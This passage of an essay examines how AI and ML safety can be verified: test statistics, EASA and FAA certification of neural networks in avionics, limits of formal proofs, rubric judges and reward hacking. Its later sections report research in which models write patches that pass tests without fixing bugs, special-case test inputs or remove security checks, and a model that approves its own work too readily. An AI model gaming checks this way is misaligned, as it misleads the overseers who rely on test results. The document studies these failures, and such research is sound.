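At 95% confidence, a run without failures rules out any p for which this chance is below 5%. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper limit on the failure rate is

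p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the system fails less than about three times in a thousand.

Aviation regulators set targets for how often a failure of each severity may happen per flight hour. If each hour counts as one trial, the testing required is:

| Level | Usual target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
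|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^−9 | 3 billion | 1,000 years |
| B | 10^−7 | 30 million | 10 years |
| C | 10^−5 | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| D | 10^−3 | 3,000 | 9 hours |

No company can test a product for a thousand years before selling it. This is a large part of why DO-178C sets objectives for how engineers develop and check software, and does not require them to measure its failure rate.

The figures also hold only if no failure occurs. A single failure raises the hours needed for level C from 300,000 to about 474,000, even if it was bad luck. If the engineers respond by retraining the network, they may have to start again, because the earlier hours were flown with a different network.

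The trials must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 300,000 images in less than three hours. But a network that misses an aircraft in one image will probably miss it in the next, so those images amount to far fewer than 300,000 independent trials.

Test conditions matter just as much. Suppose a detector runs for 300,000 hours without a failure, and the sun is low for 1% of them. Overall, the detector meets the target for level C. But the 3,000 hours with a low sun show only that it fails less than once in 1,000 hours in that light. For a pilot who usually flies at dusk, the tests therefore support a limit on the failure rate that is 100 times higher than the overall limit.

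Engineers can save a lot of time by testing the dangerous situation directly. Suppose an aircraft needs its detector to prevent a collision once in 1,000 flight hours, and the target is at most one failure in 100,000 hours. The detector may then miss one such encounter in 100, and 300 staged encounters without a miss would be enough to show that it meets this limit. A company could afford that, but it would have to justify its estimate of how often the encounters happen and show that the staged ones resemble those pilots meet.

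Testing alone therefore cannot support a claim at level A and can barely support one at level B. It can contribute a great deal at level C if someone has examined where the test data came from.

### Learning assurance

EASA uses learning assurance, a set of planned actions that give confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The finished model must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle inputs that are new or slightly altered.

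Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft systems as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side, testing each stage against the requirements at the same height. EASA worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft, to adapt this to machine learning. Their first joint project produced a W, as EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) recounts. For the aircraft detector, the steps would be roughly these:

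1. Engineers state what the detector must do and in what conditions, for example finding light aircraft within two kilometres in clear daylight.
2. They collect and label images, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose the network's design, the training method and the measures of success.
4. They train the network.
5. They check the trained network against those measures.
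6. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check that the converted network still works as it should.
8. They verify the data and the training again, independently of the earlier work.
9. They test the detector against its original requirements, and then the larger system that contains it.

The first dip of the W covers training, and the second covers putting the trained network on the aircraft. The split matters because companies train networks on large computers, with software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft, and a small difference between the training and aircraft systems could change the network's outputs.

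The conditions in step 1 make up the operational design domain. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post about EASA's latest guidance, explains that the agency treats this domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Although nobody can trace a given output to the requirement that produced it, engineers can tell whether the input lay within the conditions they had prepared for.

EASA set out detailed objectives in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper is guidance and not law, though EASA can refer to it when it considers a particular product. Bezzecchi and colleagues single out these objectives:

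| Objective | What the applicant must do | Example for the aircraft detector |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Set quality requirements for the data and check that the data meet them | Look for missing gliders and wrong labels |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and test the model on independent data | Measure the share of aircraft missed on flights that the training did not use |
| LM-03 | Identify the training software and hardware, and qualify them if their reliability is part of the argument | Record the versions used to train the final network |
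| LM-04 | Put a number on how well performance carries over to new inputs | Calculate an upper limit on the share missed |
| LM-06 | Show that conversion for the aircraft does not make the model worse | Compare outputs before and after conversion on the same images |

Exact checks fit into several of these. A script can confirm that every label lies inside its image, or that two versions of a network agree to within a set tolerance. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concluded that formal verification can help assess a model's robustness and some of its intended behaviour. None of these methods can determine whether a collection of images represents the skies in which the detector will work.

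LM-04 asks for what statisticians call a generalisation bound. A simple one uses test images that played no part in training. If the network gets a share e of n independent images wrong, then at 95% confidence its true error rate is at most

e + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 images, the second term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a detector that missed 2% of the aircraft in the test would miss at most about 3.2% in similar conditions. The bound tightens so slowly that shrinking the second term to one in 100,000 would take about 15 billion images, far more than the 3/n rule requires for a network that makes no errors. Other bounds use the complexity of the network instead, but for large networks they often exceed 100%, which makes them uninformative. Applicants typically combine such analysis with a lot of testing on difficult examples, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe.

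EASA also asks for explanations of why the model behaved as it did, with technical detail for developers and investigators and a little relevant information for pilots at the right moment. The system also has to record data in service so that the company can notice if performance gets worse and investigators can study an accident.

Recording provides statistical evidence. If 1,000 small aircraft each fly 300 hours a year with the detector, they log the 300,000 hours needed for the level C target in one year. But people are already relying on the detector during that year. mefby reports that EASA's latest guidance includes one way to avoid this, called "shadow operations", in which a system gathers experience in real conditions but nobody acts on its output.

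One objection to this approach is that evidence about a process is indirect. Nobody can calculate from a list of completed objectives how often a detector will miss an aircraft, and a careful team can still produce a bad network. A demanding process also does not guarantee good requirements. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software broadly met its requirements, but those requirements were unsafe, and neither the manufacturer nor the regulator had corrected them.

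Defenders of certification can reply that an exact check would have passed the same software, because it would have used the same requirements. They can add that the certification process at least makes people review those requirements and ask what happens when a sensor fails. The reply is fair, but it means the value of certification depends on how well the reviewers do their work.

### What EASA will accept

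EASA has limited its first approvals to the easier cases. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the agency as saying that it will "initially accept only applications" whose machine-learning parts contain nothing at level A or B. The model must also come from offline supervised learning, meaning the company trains it on examples with known answers and fixes its weights before it enters service.

The reasons given are limited experience with machine learning in operation and a lack of accepted ways to assure it. The cut-off also falls at about the point where the amount of testing required becomes infeasible. Companies cannot avoid the cut-off by making the network a small part of a larger system, because EASA does not lower a network's assurance level for that reason alone. The restriction to supervised learning excludes every model trained by reinforcement learning, even if its rewards are exact.

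EASA has a separate scale for how much the AI does by itself. At AI Level 1, it helps a person understand a situation or make a decision. At AI Level 2, it can act under human oversight, and at AI Level 3, it acts with little or no human involvement during operation. A device that suggests a radio frequency would be at AI Level 1 whatever its design assurance level.

EASA started to turn its guidance into formal rules on 10 November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and adds unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without known answers. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA intends to extend the framework later to reinforcement learning and generative AI.

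These rules are not yet in force. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses as of September. A second proposal will then apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

### Reinforcement learning in Issue 03

EASA's guidance has moved ahead of its rules. On 3 June 2026 the agency published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and AI Level 3 (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August, and the text could still change.

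Reinforcement learning needs different evidence because the developer does not start with a set of right answers. When an aircraft controller learns in a simulator, the scenarios serve as its training data. According to mefby's description of the opening chapters of Issue 03, EASA wants scenarios, like data, to be correct, complete and representative.

The reward takes the role that labels have in supervised learning, but a mistake in it can affect every scenario, while a wrong label affects only one example. If a controller earned points for arriving early and the designer forgot to penalize flying too close to other traffic, even a perfectly representative set of scenarios would not fix the omission. Engineers would need to review the reward as carefully as any other requirement, then test the trained controller against measures that the reward did not include.

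Researchers have begun to organise such evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety argument about a machine-learning component. The paper's example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting anything, a much simpler case than an airliner.

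Issue 03 may also loosen a long-standing practice. Certification has traditionally considered the harm a failure could do and given no credit for accidents a system might prevent. According to mefby, EASA now proposes allowing the required assurance level to drop by one for a system with a demonstrated net safety benefit. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would never apply where a failure could be catastrophic. This makes sense for a detector that warns of traffic the pilot would otherwise miss. But it depends heavily on the estimate of how many accidents the system prevents, which a company has a strong incentive to inflate.

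### Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser

The FAA is learning from individual products before it writes general guidance, the opposite of EASA's approach. A company proposes a use of machine learning and agrees with the FAA, in a document called an issue paper, on what evidence would show that the use complies with existing rules. For now, the FAA is considering only models that stay fixed after training.

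Collins Aerospace, an American manufacturer of aircraft electronics, used this process for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. In this function, a compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computing. Collins deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm. It is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice.

Collins first gave the FAA a white paper that described three things: the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results on accuracy and reliability. The two sides then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The network had to meet the same level of assurance as conventional software would, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report. (One of them, Cofer, works for Collins.)

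This is a precedent, since a regulator has accepted in writing that evidence about data and training can support the approval of a neural network. But the case did not raise most of the hard questions. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at level D, so the failure of coverage does not matter there. The original algorithm presumably also gives the right answer for any input, so engineers could measure the network's error on as many cases as they like, whereas no such algorithm exists for spotting aircraft in a photograph.

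### Daedalean's traffic detector

Daedalean's product is a harder test. It uses cameras and a neural network to find other aircraft, and the company is seeking approval at level C. A single image can satisfy the coverage requirement at that level, so the case for approval has to rest on the data, the training and the performance tests. Daedalean also helped EASA devise the W-shaped process for judging such products. Regulators often work with companies on new technology because few other people understand it, but it would be reassuring to see the process work for a company that didn't help design it.

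Approval has taken longer than expected. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of AI systems by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* then quoted Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, as saying that a traffic detection system, whose maker he did not name, might be certified early in 2026. In September 2026, EASA (2026) gave Asian and Pacific regulators an overview of its work on AI, which mentions no such approval and describes AI that assists aircrew as something the industry is still exploring.

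### The joint standard

Companies would prefer one standard that both regulators accept, as they have with DO-178C. A joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation, has been preparing one under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. It uses the W-shaped process and learning assurance, while DO-178C still applies to the code that runs the finished model.

The standard treats a model and the software that prepares its inputs and outputs as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. For the aircraft detector, this would include the code that resizes each image before it enters the network. If that code blurred distant aircraft, testing the network alone would not reveal the problem. After combining the parts, the engineers must also check that the model installed on the aircraft still performs like the one they trained.

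In the latest schedule that Bezzecchi and colleagues give, the standard's first release has moved to mid-2026. EASA was worried that the standard would come too late to support the agency's new rules, and its September overview does not mention the standard. The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process and does not address the finished model enough.

The first release will cover only levels C and D. The working group, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B. A company that wanted to use a neural network for a function whose failure could bring down an aircraft would therefore have no agreed standard to follow.

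## Which safety properties can be written as exact checks

Certification leaves a good deal to human judgement, and people who favour exact checks would like programs to take over more of it. How much a program can take over depends on the property. An exact check needs four things:

- **A formal vocabulary.** Someone can state the property in terms that a program can evaluate, such as numbers, dates and entries in a list.
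- **Access to the facts.** The program can obtain whatever information the property depends on.
- **A bounded input space.** This matters if the check has to cover everything a system might do, and not just one output. The possible inputs must then form a set that a program can work through or a proof can cover.
- **Agreement on the rule.** The people responsible accept the same rule, or somebody has the authority to choose one.

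A £100 limit on refunds meets all four conditions, but a requirement that refunds be fair does not, because fairness has no formal vocabulary and people disagree about what it means.

### A drafted prescription

In this fictional example, a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft prescriptions for a doctor to sign. The patient's record lists a weight of 70 kg, and the hospital limits each dose of the drug to 15 mg per kilogram. The assistant drafts a prescription for two 500 mg tablets four times a day for five days, 40 tablets in all, and adds a short explanation for the patient.

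| Requirement | Can a program evaluate it? | Where are the facts? | Is there an agreed rule? | Exact check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of tablets is right | Yes: 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 | In the draft | Yes, arithmetic | Yes |
| No dose exceeds the maximum per kilogram | Yes: 1,000 mg is below 70 × 15 = 1,050 mg | In the draft, the record and the drug list | Yes, the hospital's limit | Yes, for the recorded weight |
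| The drug has no listed interaction with the patient's other drugs | Yes, by looking up each pair | In the record and the interaction list | Yes, the list | Yes, for recorded drugs and listed interactions |
| The recorded weight is current | Yes, by comparing it with a new measurement | On the ward | Yes, for example within 2 kg | Only after someone weighs the patient |
| The treatment suits the patient | No | Partly in the record, partly in what the patient wants | Doctors may disagree | No |
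| The explanation does not mislead | No | Partly in how the patient will understand it | No | No |

Suppose illness has reduced the patient's weight to 52 kg since the last measurement. The limit should now be 780 mg, so each 1,000 mg dose is 28% too high, but the program still uses the old limit of 1,050 mg and accepts the draft. Better code would not fix this, because the program doesn't have the current weight. A nurse could catch the error by weighing the patient. If the hospital installed beds that weigh patients automatically, a program could catch it too, within the accuracy of the beds' measurements. So a property can become checkable when somebody starts recording the facts it depends on.

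More measurements would not settle whether the treatment suits the patient, because two patients with the same record may disagree about whether to accept severe side effects for a chance of living longer. This would remain true even if the hospital added rules about kidney function, age and allergies that a program could check. The explanation given to the patient is just as hard to check, because a true statement such as "Most people take this drug without problems" can still mislead a patient whose other illness makes problems likely.

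Even an agreed rule can have exceptions. A doctor may deliberately exceed the usual maximum dose to relieve a dying patient's pain. The program can block that prescription or let it through with a warning, but somebody at the hospital has to decide which.

Each of these checks applies to a single draft. Showing that the assistant will never draft an overdose is harder, and how hard depends on what inputs it accepts. Suppose a dose calculator accepts one of 500 drugs and a weight between 1 and 300 kg, in steps of 0.1 kg. That makes about 1.5 million combinations, and a computer can test them all. If the assistant also reads doctors' notes, nobody can test every possible note, so the hospital would do better to check each draft.

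### The gap in formal mathematics

A proof checker certifies only the formal statement, so somebody has to translate the intended problem into that statement. This translation can go wrong even in mathematics, which looks like the easiest place to write exact checks because it has a formal vocabulary, its truths do not depend on measurements, and mathematicians mostly agree on the rules of proof. As measurements of how often the translation goes wrong, Gupta and Joshi cite an audit with 4,833 findings and a pipeline whose accepted answers were right 84.5% of the time. Both figures need explanation.

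In their audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, 10,318 problems in all. Most of the 4,833 findings are warnings. The checkers look for risky patterns, such as a division with no condition to rule out zero, and report any they cannot prove harmless. Possible division by zero, for which Lean returns 0, accounts for 1,518 findings. Some warnings are false alarms. On ProverBench, one of the five collections, a language model that read the surrounding code dismissed 35% of the warnings.

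The 398 confirmed faults are more certain, but they are unevenly distributed. ProverBench accounts for 208 of them, mostly because its files assert statements as axioms, which lets a model "prove" a problem by citing the axiom.

The checkers also miss errors of meaning. One ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)^n, where u = y − 2x

The equation rearranges to u² − 3x² = 1, so the formula should be u + x√3 = (2 + √3)^n, with x and u swapped. The values x = 0 and y = 1 solve the equation, but the printed formula would make √3 a power of 2 + √3, which it is not. Because the source was wrong, even a perfect translation into Lean would be wrong. In another case, the Lean version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős was weaker than what he had meant, which allowed an AI system called Aristotle to solve it with a trivial proof. Nobody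 had noticed the difference until then.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether two language models could find such errors in 92 problems whose faults people had already identified. One, GPT-5.2, caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. A person still has to check every warning, and people make mistakes too. The audit itself describes a theorem as false because it omits the condition that a vector space has finite dimension, but the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library accepts.

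Faulty statements make scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that had been impossible to prove. Two models had solved none of them before the corrections, and afterwards one solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores because they are easier to prove.

The 84.5% comes from Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, who wanted to reward correct maths answers without an answer key. Their pipeline takes the most common answer among a model's attempts and translates the problem and that answer into Lean. A language model then judges whether the translation is faithful, and a prover searches for a proof. Chen and colleagues compared the result with that of an ordinary learned judge:

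| Verifier | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and Lean proof | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| Learned judge | 75.9% | 96.1% |

More than 15% of the answers that came with a valid Lean proof were wrong. Suppose a problem asks for the largest whole number whose square is below 20, and the translation drops the word "largest". The wrong answer, 3, then has a valid proof. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the translation and the judgement of whether it was faithful, and their other results fit that explanation. A longer search finds more proofs but cannot correct a mistranslated problem. When the prover made 16 attempts instead of one, the share of correct answers that were accepted rose from about 30% to nearly 90%, but the share of accepted answers that were correct stayed at about 85%.

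The pipeline is still the better of the two if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. But a learned judge decides whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original answer, so the pipeline is not an exact check of that answer.

### Models of the physical world

Outside mathematics, the formal statement also has to describe the world. Andrew Dickson argues that formal verification for AI safety fails at this point. He mainly criticizes guaranteed safe AI, the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to prove that an AI system meets a specification relative to a mathematical model of the world.

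Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a complete symbolic model of physics, chemistry or biology. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on software for landing the Perseverance rover on Mars. They proved that the design was free of certain errors, but not that the rover would land safely or that no transistor would fail. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

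He also argues that the most serious threats are the hardest to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a machine that makes DNA should produce a sequence only with a proof that the risk of harm is below some limit. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does would require simulating a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the proposal calls for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

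This argument is strong against a proof that covers every new sequence, but it assumes that only a full simulation would be enough. A machine could instead reject every sequence except those that biologists already have good reason to consider harmless. That would require much less biology. However, it would block a lot of legitimate research, and someone would still have to show that the permitted sequences are harmless in combination.

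In one reply, Agustín Martínez Suñe disputes Dickson's claim that defenders expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero. He points out that the specification can include probabilities, so the aim is a measurable limit on the risk. Dickson himself finds rough estimates of failure rates much more reasonable than guarantees. The correction is fair, but it does not answer his main objection. A proof that the risk is below one in a million holds only if the model's probabilities are right, and nobody has reliable probabilities for an unfamiliar virus.

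Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She defends using the approach for AI systems that may be too dangerous for people to deal with directly, because they might learn to exploit human psychology. A commenter on the post asks how anyone could specify that an AI will not exploit people in this way, or build a "sound overapproximation" of human psychology, a model that includes every way people might react.

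A model of human reactions in which any sentence might make a reader do anything would include every real reaction, but then no sentence could be proved harmless. A narrower model would allow some proofs, but someone would have to justify leaving out the other reactions. The approach can avoid this problem if the AI doesn't talk to people at all and outputs only, for example, a schedule for a power network, which a program checks against the network's limits. The same commenter asks what share of economically valuable work an AI could still do under this restriction.

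A guarantee about an AI system depends on assumptions about the world, such as how well a car's brakes work. Monitoring the system while it runs can detect when one of these assumptions stops holding, so it is useful even with a guarantee. A critic in the discussion of Ammann's post approves of monitoring but goes too far in saying that a real guarantee would make it pointless.

AI will probably make formal proofs and translations much easier to produce, as some defenders also expect. But this will help only with properties that people can already state, and only when they have another way to obtain the facts needed to check them, such as a patient's weight.

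The two sides agree most about software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software but doubts that it can replace other work on AI safety. Another commenter on Ammann's post thinks software security is the part of the plan most worth saving. Software suits exact checks because programmers can define what a program should do, and a proof checker can read the whole program. ARIA has also moved its programme towards software. Proofs about software might stop someone from breaking into the computer that controls the DNA machine, although they will not stop someone from making a virus.

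### What undecidability rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes. Unless all programs have such a property or none do, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. People sometimes take this to mean that it is impossible to prove an AI system safe.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print an overdose. Suppose one could. Take any program P, and write a new program Q that runs P without printing anything and then prints an overdose. Q prints the overdose exactly when P finishes, so running the checker on Q would determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

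So there can be no universal checker that handles every program, always answers and is always right. But Rice's theorem leaves a good deal possible:

- Engineers can prove a property of a particular program, especially if they design the program with the proof in mind.
- A sound checker can answer "unknown". A hospital that rejected every program with that answer would turn away some safe ones but would never accept an unsafe one.
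- An algorithm can decide the question for a restricted class of programs. A neural network of fixed size performs a fixed number of operations, so checking it may take far too long, but it is not undecidable.
- A program can check each output, such as a drafted dose, whatever system produced it.

A language model that writes a response of limited length stops after a limited number of operations. Rice's theorem becomes relevant if an agent can write and run its own programs with no limit on time or memory. Real computers have limited memory, so an algorithm could in principle work through all their possible states, but there are far too many for that to be practical. The number of states is a much bigger problem for engineers than undecidability.

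A system can be safe even if the chosen axioms cannot prove that it is. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that for any consistent and reasonably strong set of axioms that a program can list, there is a program that runs forever although the axioms cannot prove that it does. Some supporters of formal methods mistakenly argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that every safe system must have a formal proof of its safety, but that theorem covers only statements that hold in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms.

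The hospital cannot check whether an explanation misleads because "this explanation misleads" has no agreed definition to give to an algorithm. Neither theorem explains this problem. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, but that property is still exactly defined.

### Checklists and rubrics

One way to deal with a vague requirement is to split it into smaller questions. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, tested this at the AI company Cohere. A language model turns each prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions, and a learned judge answers each one separately. If a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the list has three questions. With K questions, where Y_k is 1 if the response meets requirement k and 0 if it does not, the share of requirements met is

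(Y_1 + … + Y_K)/K

The training reward uses the judge's answers in place of the true values. A response that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3, so the model can learn from partial success.

Dash and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check exactly. This allowed them to compare learned judges with the exact rules. The model scored 73.89% before training, and after 200 training steps its scores were:

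| Where the list came from | Who checked it | Score with the 20B judge | Score with the 120B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, before training | Learned judge | 75.07% | 80.97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Learned judge | 82.41% | 84.00% |
| The true list of requirements | Learned judge | 85.90% | 86.58% |
| The true list of requirements | Exact rules | 87.20% | 87.20% |

(The judges had 20 and 120 billion parameters. The last row used no judge, so its score is the same in both columns.)

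The table separates errors in the lists of requirements from errors by the judge. With the larger judge and DeepSeek-R1's lists, the model scored 3.2 points below the one trained on exact rules. Replacing those lists with the true requirements recovered 2.6 points, and the judge's mistakes account for the other 0.6. With the smaller judge, the same change recovered 3.5 of 4.8 points. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences of a point or less mean little, but most of the loss seems to come from writing the wrong list.

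Splitting the requirement into a list helped the weaker judge more. After 500 steps of training with the smaller judge, the score was 84.20% with lists and 80.80% with a single verdict on the whole response. With the larger judge, the single verdict did slightly better, at 85.58% against 85.00%. Dash and colleagues explain that averaging several judgements cancels out some of the judge's random errors, if the errors are not all alike. A strong judge makes fewer such errors, so averaging helps it less.

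A checklist is inexact at two steps, because one model writes the questions and another answers them. Dash and colleagues tested two judges on the true requirements, and both wrongly accepted about 28% or 29% of those that a response had not met. A program could have checked all of these requirements without error. Developers should therefore use a learned judge only for questions that a program cannot answer.

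Averaging is also a poor way to treat dangerous mistakes. Suppose a draft prescription meets five of six requirements, and the sixth is the maximum dose. It earns 5/6, or 83%, for a potentially fatal overdose. If the hospital wants a draft to pass only when it meets every requirement, it should multiply the values instead:

Y_1 × Y_2 × … × Y_K

The product of the scores is 0 if any requirement fails. Dash and colleagues treat this strict standard as the ideal, and the average as a relaxation that may make training easier. Training on the product would remove the partial credit that made the checklist useful. A compromise is to give partial credit for minor requirements but no reward if a draft breaks a safety rule.

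The experiment also leaves the hardest cases untested, because exact rules could have checked every requirement that IFEval measures. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may not split into separate yes-or-no questions. For example, a treatment could pass every question on a sensible list and still be wrong for the patient because of how the answers combine. Dash and colleagues also tried letting the model judge its own responses, which removes the need for a separate judge. Without safeguards, the score fell to 55.1% as the model approved its own work too readily. With safeguards, it reached 77.02%.

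Rubrics for vaguer tasks can include criteria that no program has a rule for checking, such as "explains when to seek urgent help". The studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey measured the errors of model judges by comparing their verdicts with those of a panel of leading models. On medical rubrics, a weak judge accepted 10.3% of the criteria that the panel marked as unmet and rejected 6.8% of those it marked as met. On science rubrics, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. These rates measure disagreement between models, so they will not reveal a mistake that the whole panel makes.

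The choice of judge matters a great deal when the criteria are difficult. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, 18 judges ranged in accuracy from about 56% to 85% (guessing would give 50%). How the rubric is written also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 35.9 for models whose rubrics drew on such answers. An expert's answer evidently helps the rubric writer notice what a good response should contain.

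### Bounded proxies

A developer can instead keep the check exact and replace the property with a bounded proxy, a narrower property that a program can check and that usually accompanies the one people care about. The hospital cannot tell from its records whether a weight is current, but it can check whether someone measured it in the last 30 days. Similarly, it can check that an explanation mentions every serious side effect on a list, though not whether the explanation misleads.

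A proxy check gives an exact, repeatable result, but it doesn't measure the safety property itself. A patient whose weight was recorded as 70 kg three weeks ago passes the 30-day check even if they now weigh 52 kg. An explanation can mention every side effect and still mislead by describing a common one as rare.

The answer match used in training is a proxy for whether the answer is right, and it works well where right answers have few forms. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the maths answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, and the checkers accept 86% to 93% of all right answers on average. On general science questions, where people can phrase the same answer in many ways, they accept only 35% to 58% of the right ones. A developer can permit more forms, but each new rule may also let in wrong answers. One checker in the survey accepted answers that were off by one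 whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

Whoever chooses a proxy can often choose which mistakes it makes. The hospital could require a weight measured in the last 24 hours instead of the last 30 days. That would prevent most overdoses caused by old weights, but it would delay urgent prescriptions for patients whose weight has not changed in years.

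## Whether a passed check is still evidence after training against it

A check that works well on a model's outputs may work badly after a developer trains the model to pass it. Defenders of exact rewards expect the trained model to pass because it has become better at the task. Critics expect training to reward outputs that the check wrongly passes.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard questions and gets 50 right. The check accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones, so 19 wrong answers pass along with the 50 right ones. Of the 69 accepted answers, 27.5% are wrong. Training could then go either way:

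| | Right answers | Wrong answers that pass | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 19 of 950 | 27.5% |
| The model learns to solve the problems | 800 | 4 of 200 | 0.5% |
| The model learns a trick that always passes | 50 | 950 of 950 | 95% |

The check follows the same rules in all three rows. In the last row, a pass is no evidence that an answer is right, because wrong answers are as likely to pass as right ones.

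Exact rewards eliminate reward hacking if the check accepts no wrong outputs. But a program can compile and still do the wrong thing, and a proof checker will accept a proof of a faulty formal statement. An earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, which Gupta and Joshi cite, presents exact rewards as effectively eliminating reward hacking because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Whether that holds in practice depends largely on how often real checks accept wrong outputs.

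### How often checkers are wrong

Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. Most of these had been rejected because the model used a different language, format or notation from the answer key. The error rate also depends heavily on settings. Four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equal to the key.

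Unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because they don't cover every input. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to 80 times their original number, the measured success rates of models fell by up to 28.9%. Answer checkers, by contrast, can reject right answers because they don't recognize every way of writing them.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for such faults in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives a model real bug reports from open-source projects and runs tests on the patches it writes. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, then compared each one that passed with the project's own fix on a handful of inputs. In 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the real fix.

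Gupta and Joshi give 28.5% for this benchmark, a figure from an earlier version of the study. The revised figure is lower because Rajan now compares every passing patch with the real fix. Patches passed in 14 tasks, but in three of those tasks every passing patch matched the real fix.

A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found loopholes in an average of 57.8% of the tasks, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The rate also overstates how much passing code is plainly wrong, because a patch can differ from the official fix on an unusual input and still be acceptable. Rajan found that only 8.2% of tasks with the weaker model, and 21.8% with the stronger one, had a difference on an input described in the bug report.

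Tests can also be too strict. According to Rajan, OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found that the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks reject correct solutions. The share is probably lower across the whole benchmark, because a faulty test can make a task look hard. OpenAI later audited another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

Loopholes matter only if models use them. Rajan examined 873 patches from a coding model's training data, which the developers had kept because they passed their tests. A model reviewed the patches and judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes, and other reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%. All the reviewers were models, so they may have made the same mistakes. Some of the wrong patches checked for the test's own inputs, and others removed security checks. On the public leaderboard of DeepSWE, another coding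 benchmark, a similar review found only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed, although attacks had found loopholes in 9 of the benchmark's 112 tasks. Models that are just trying to solve a task seldom use the loopholes that a deliberate attack can find, but training on the tests might make them do so more often.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

To see how errors affect training, write FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, and give every accepted answer a reward of 1. A right answer then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong answer earns FPR. The gap between them is

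J = 1 − FPR − FNR

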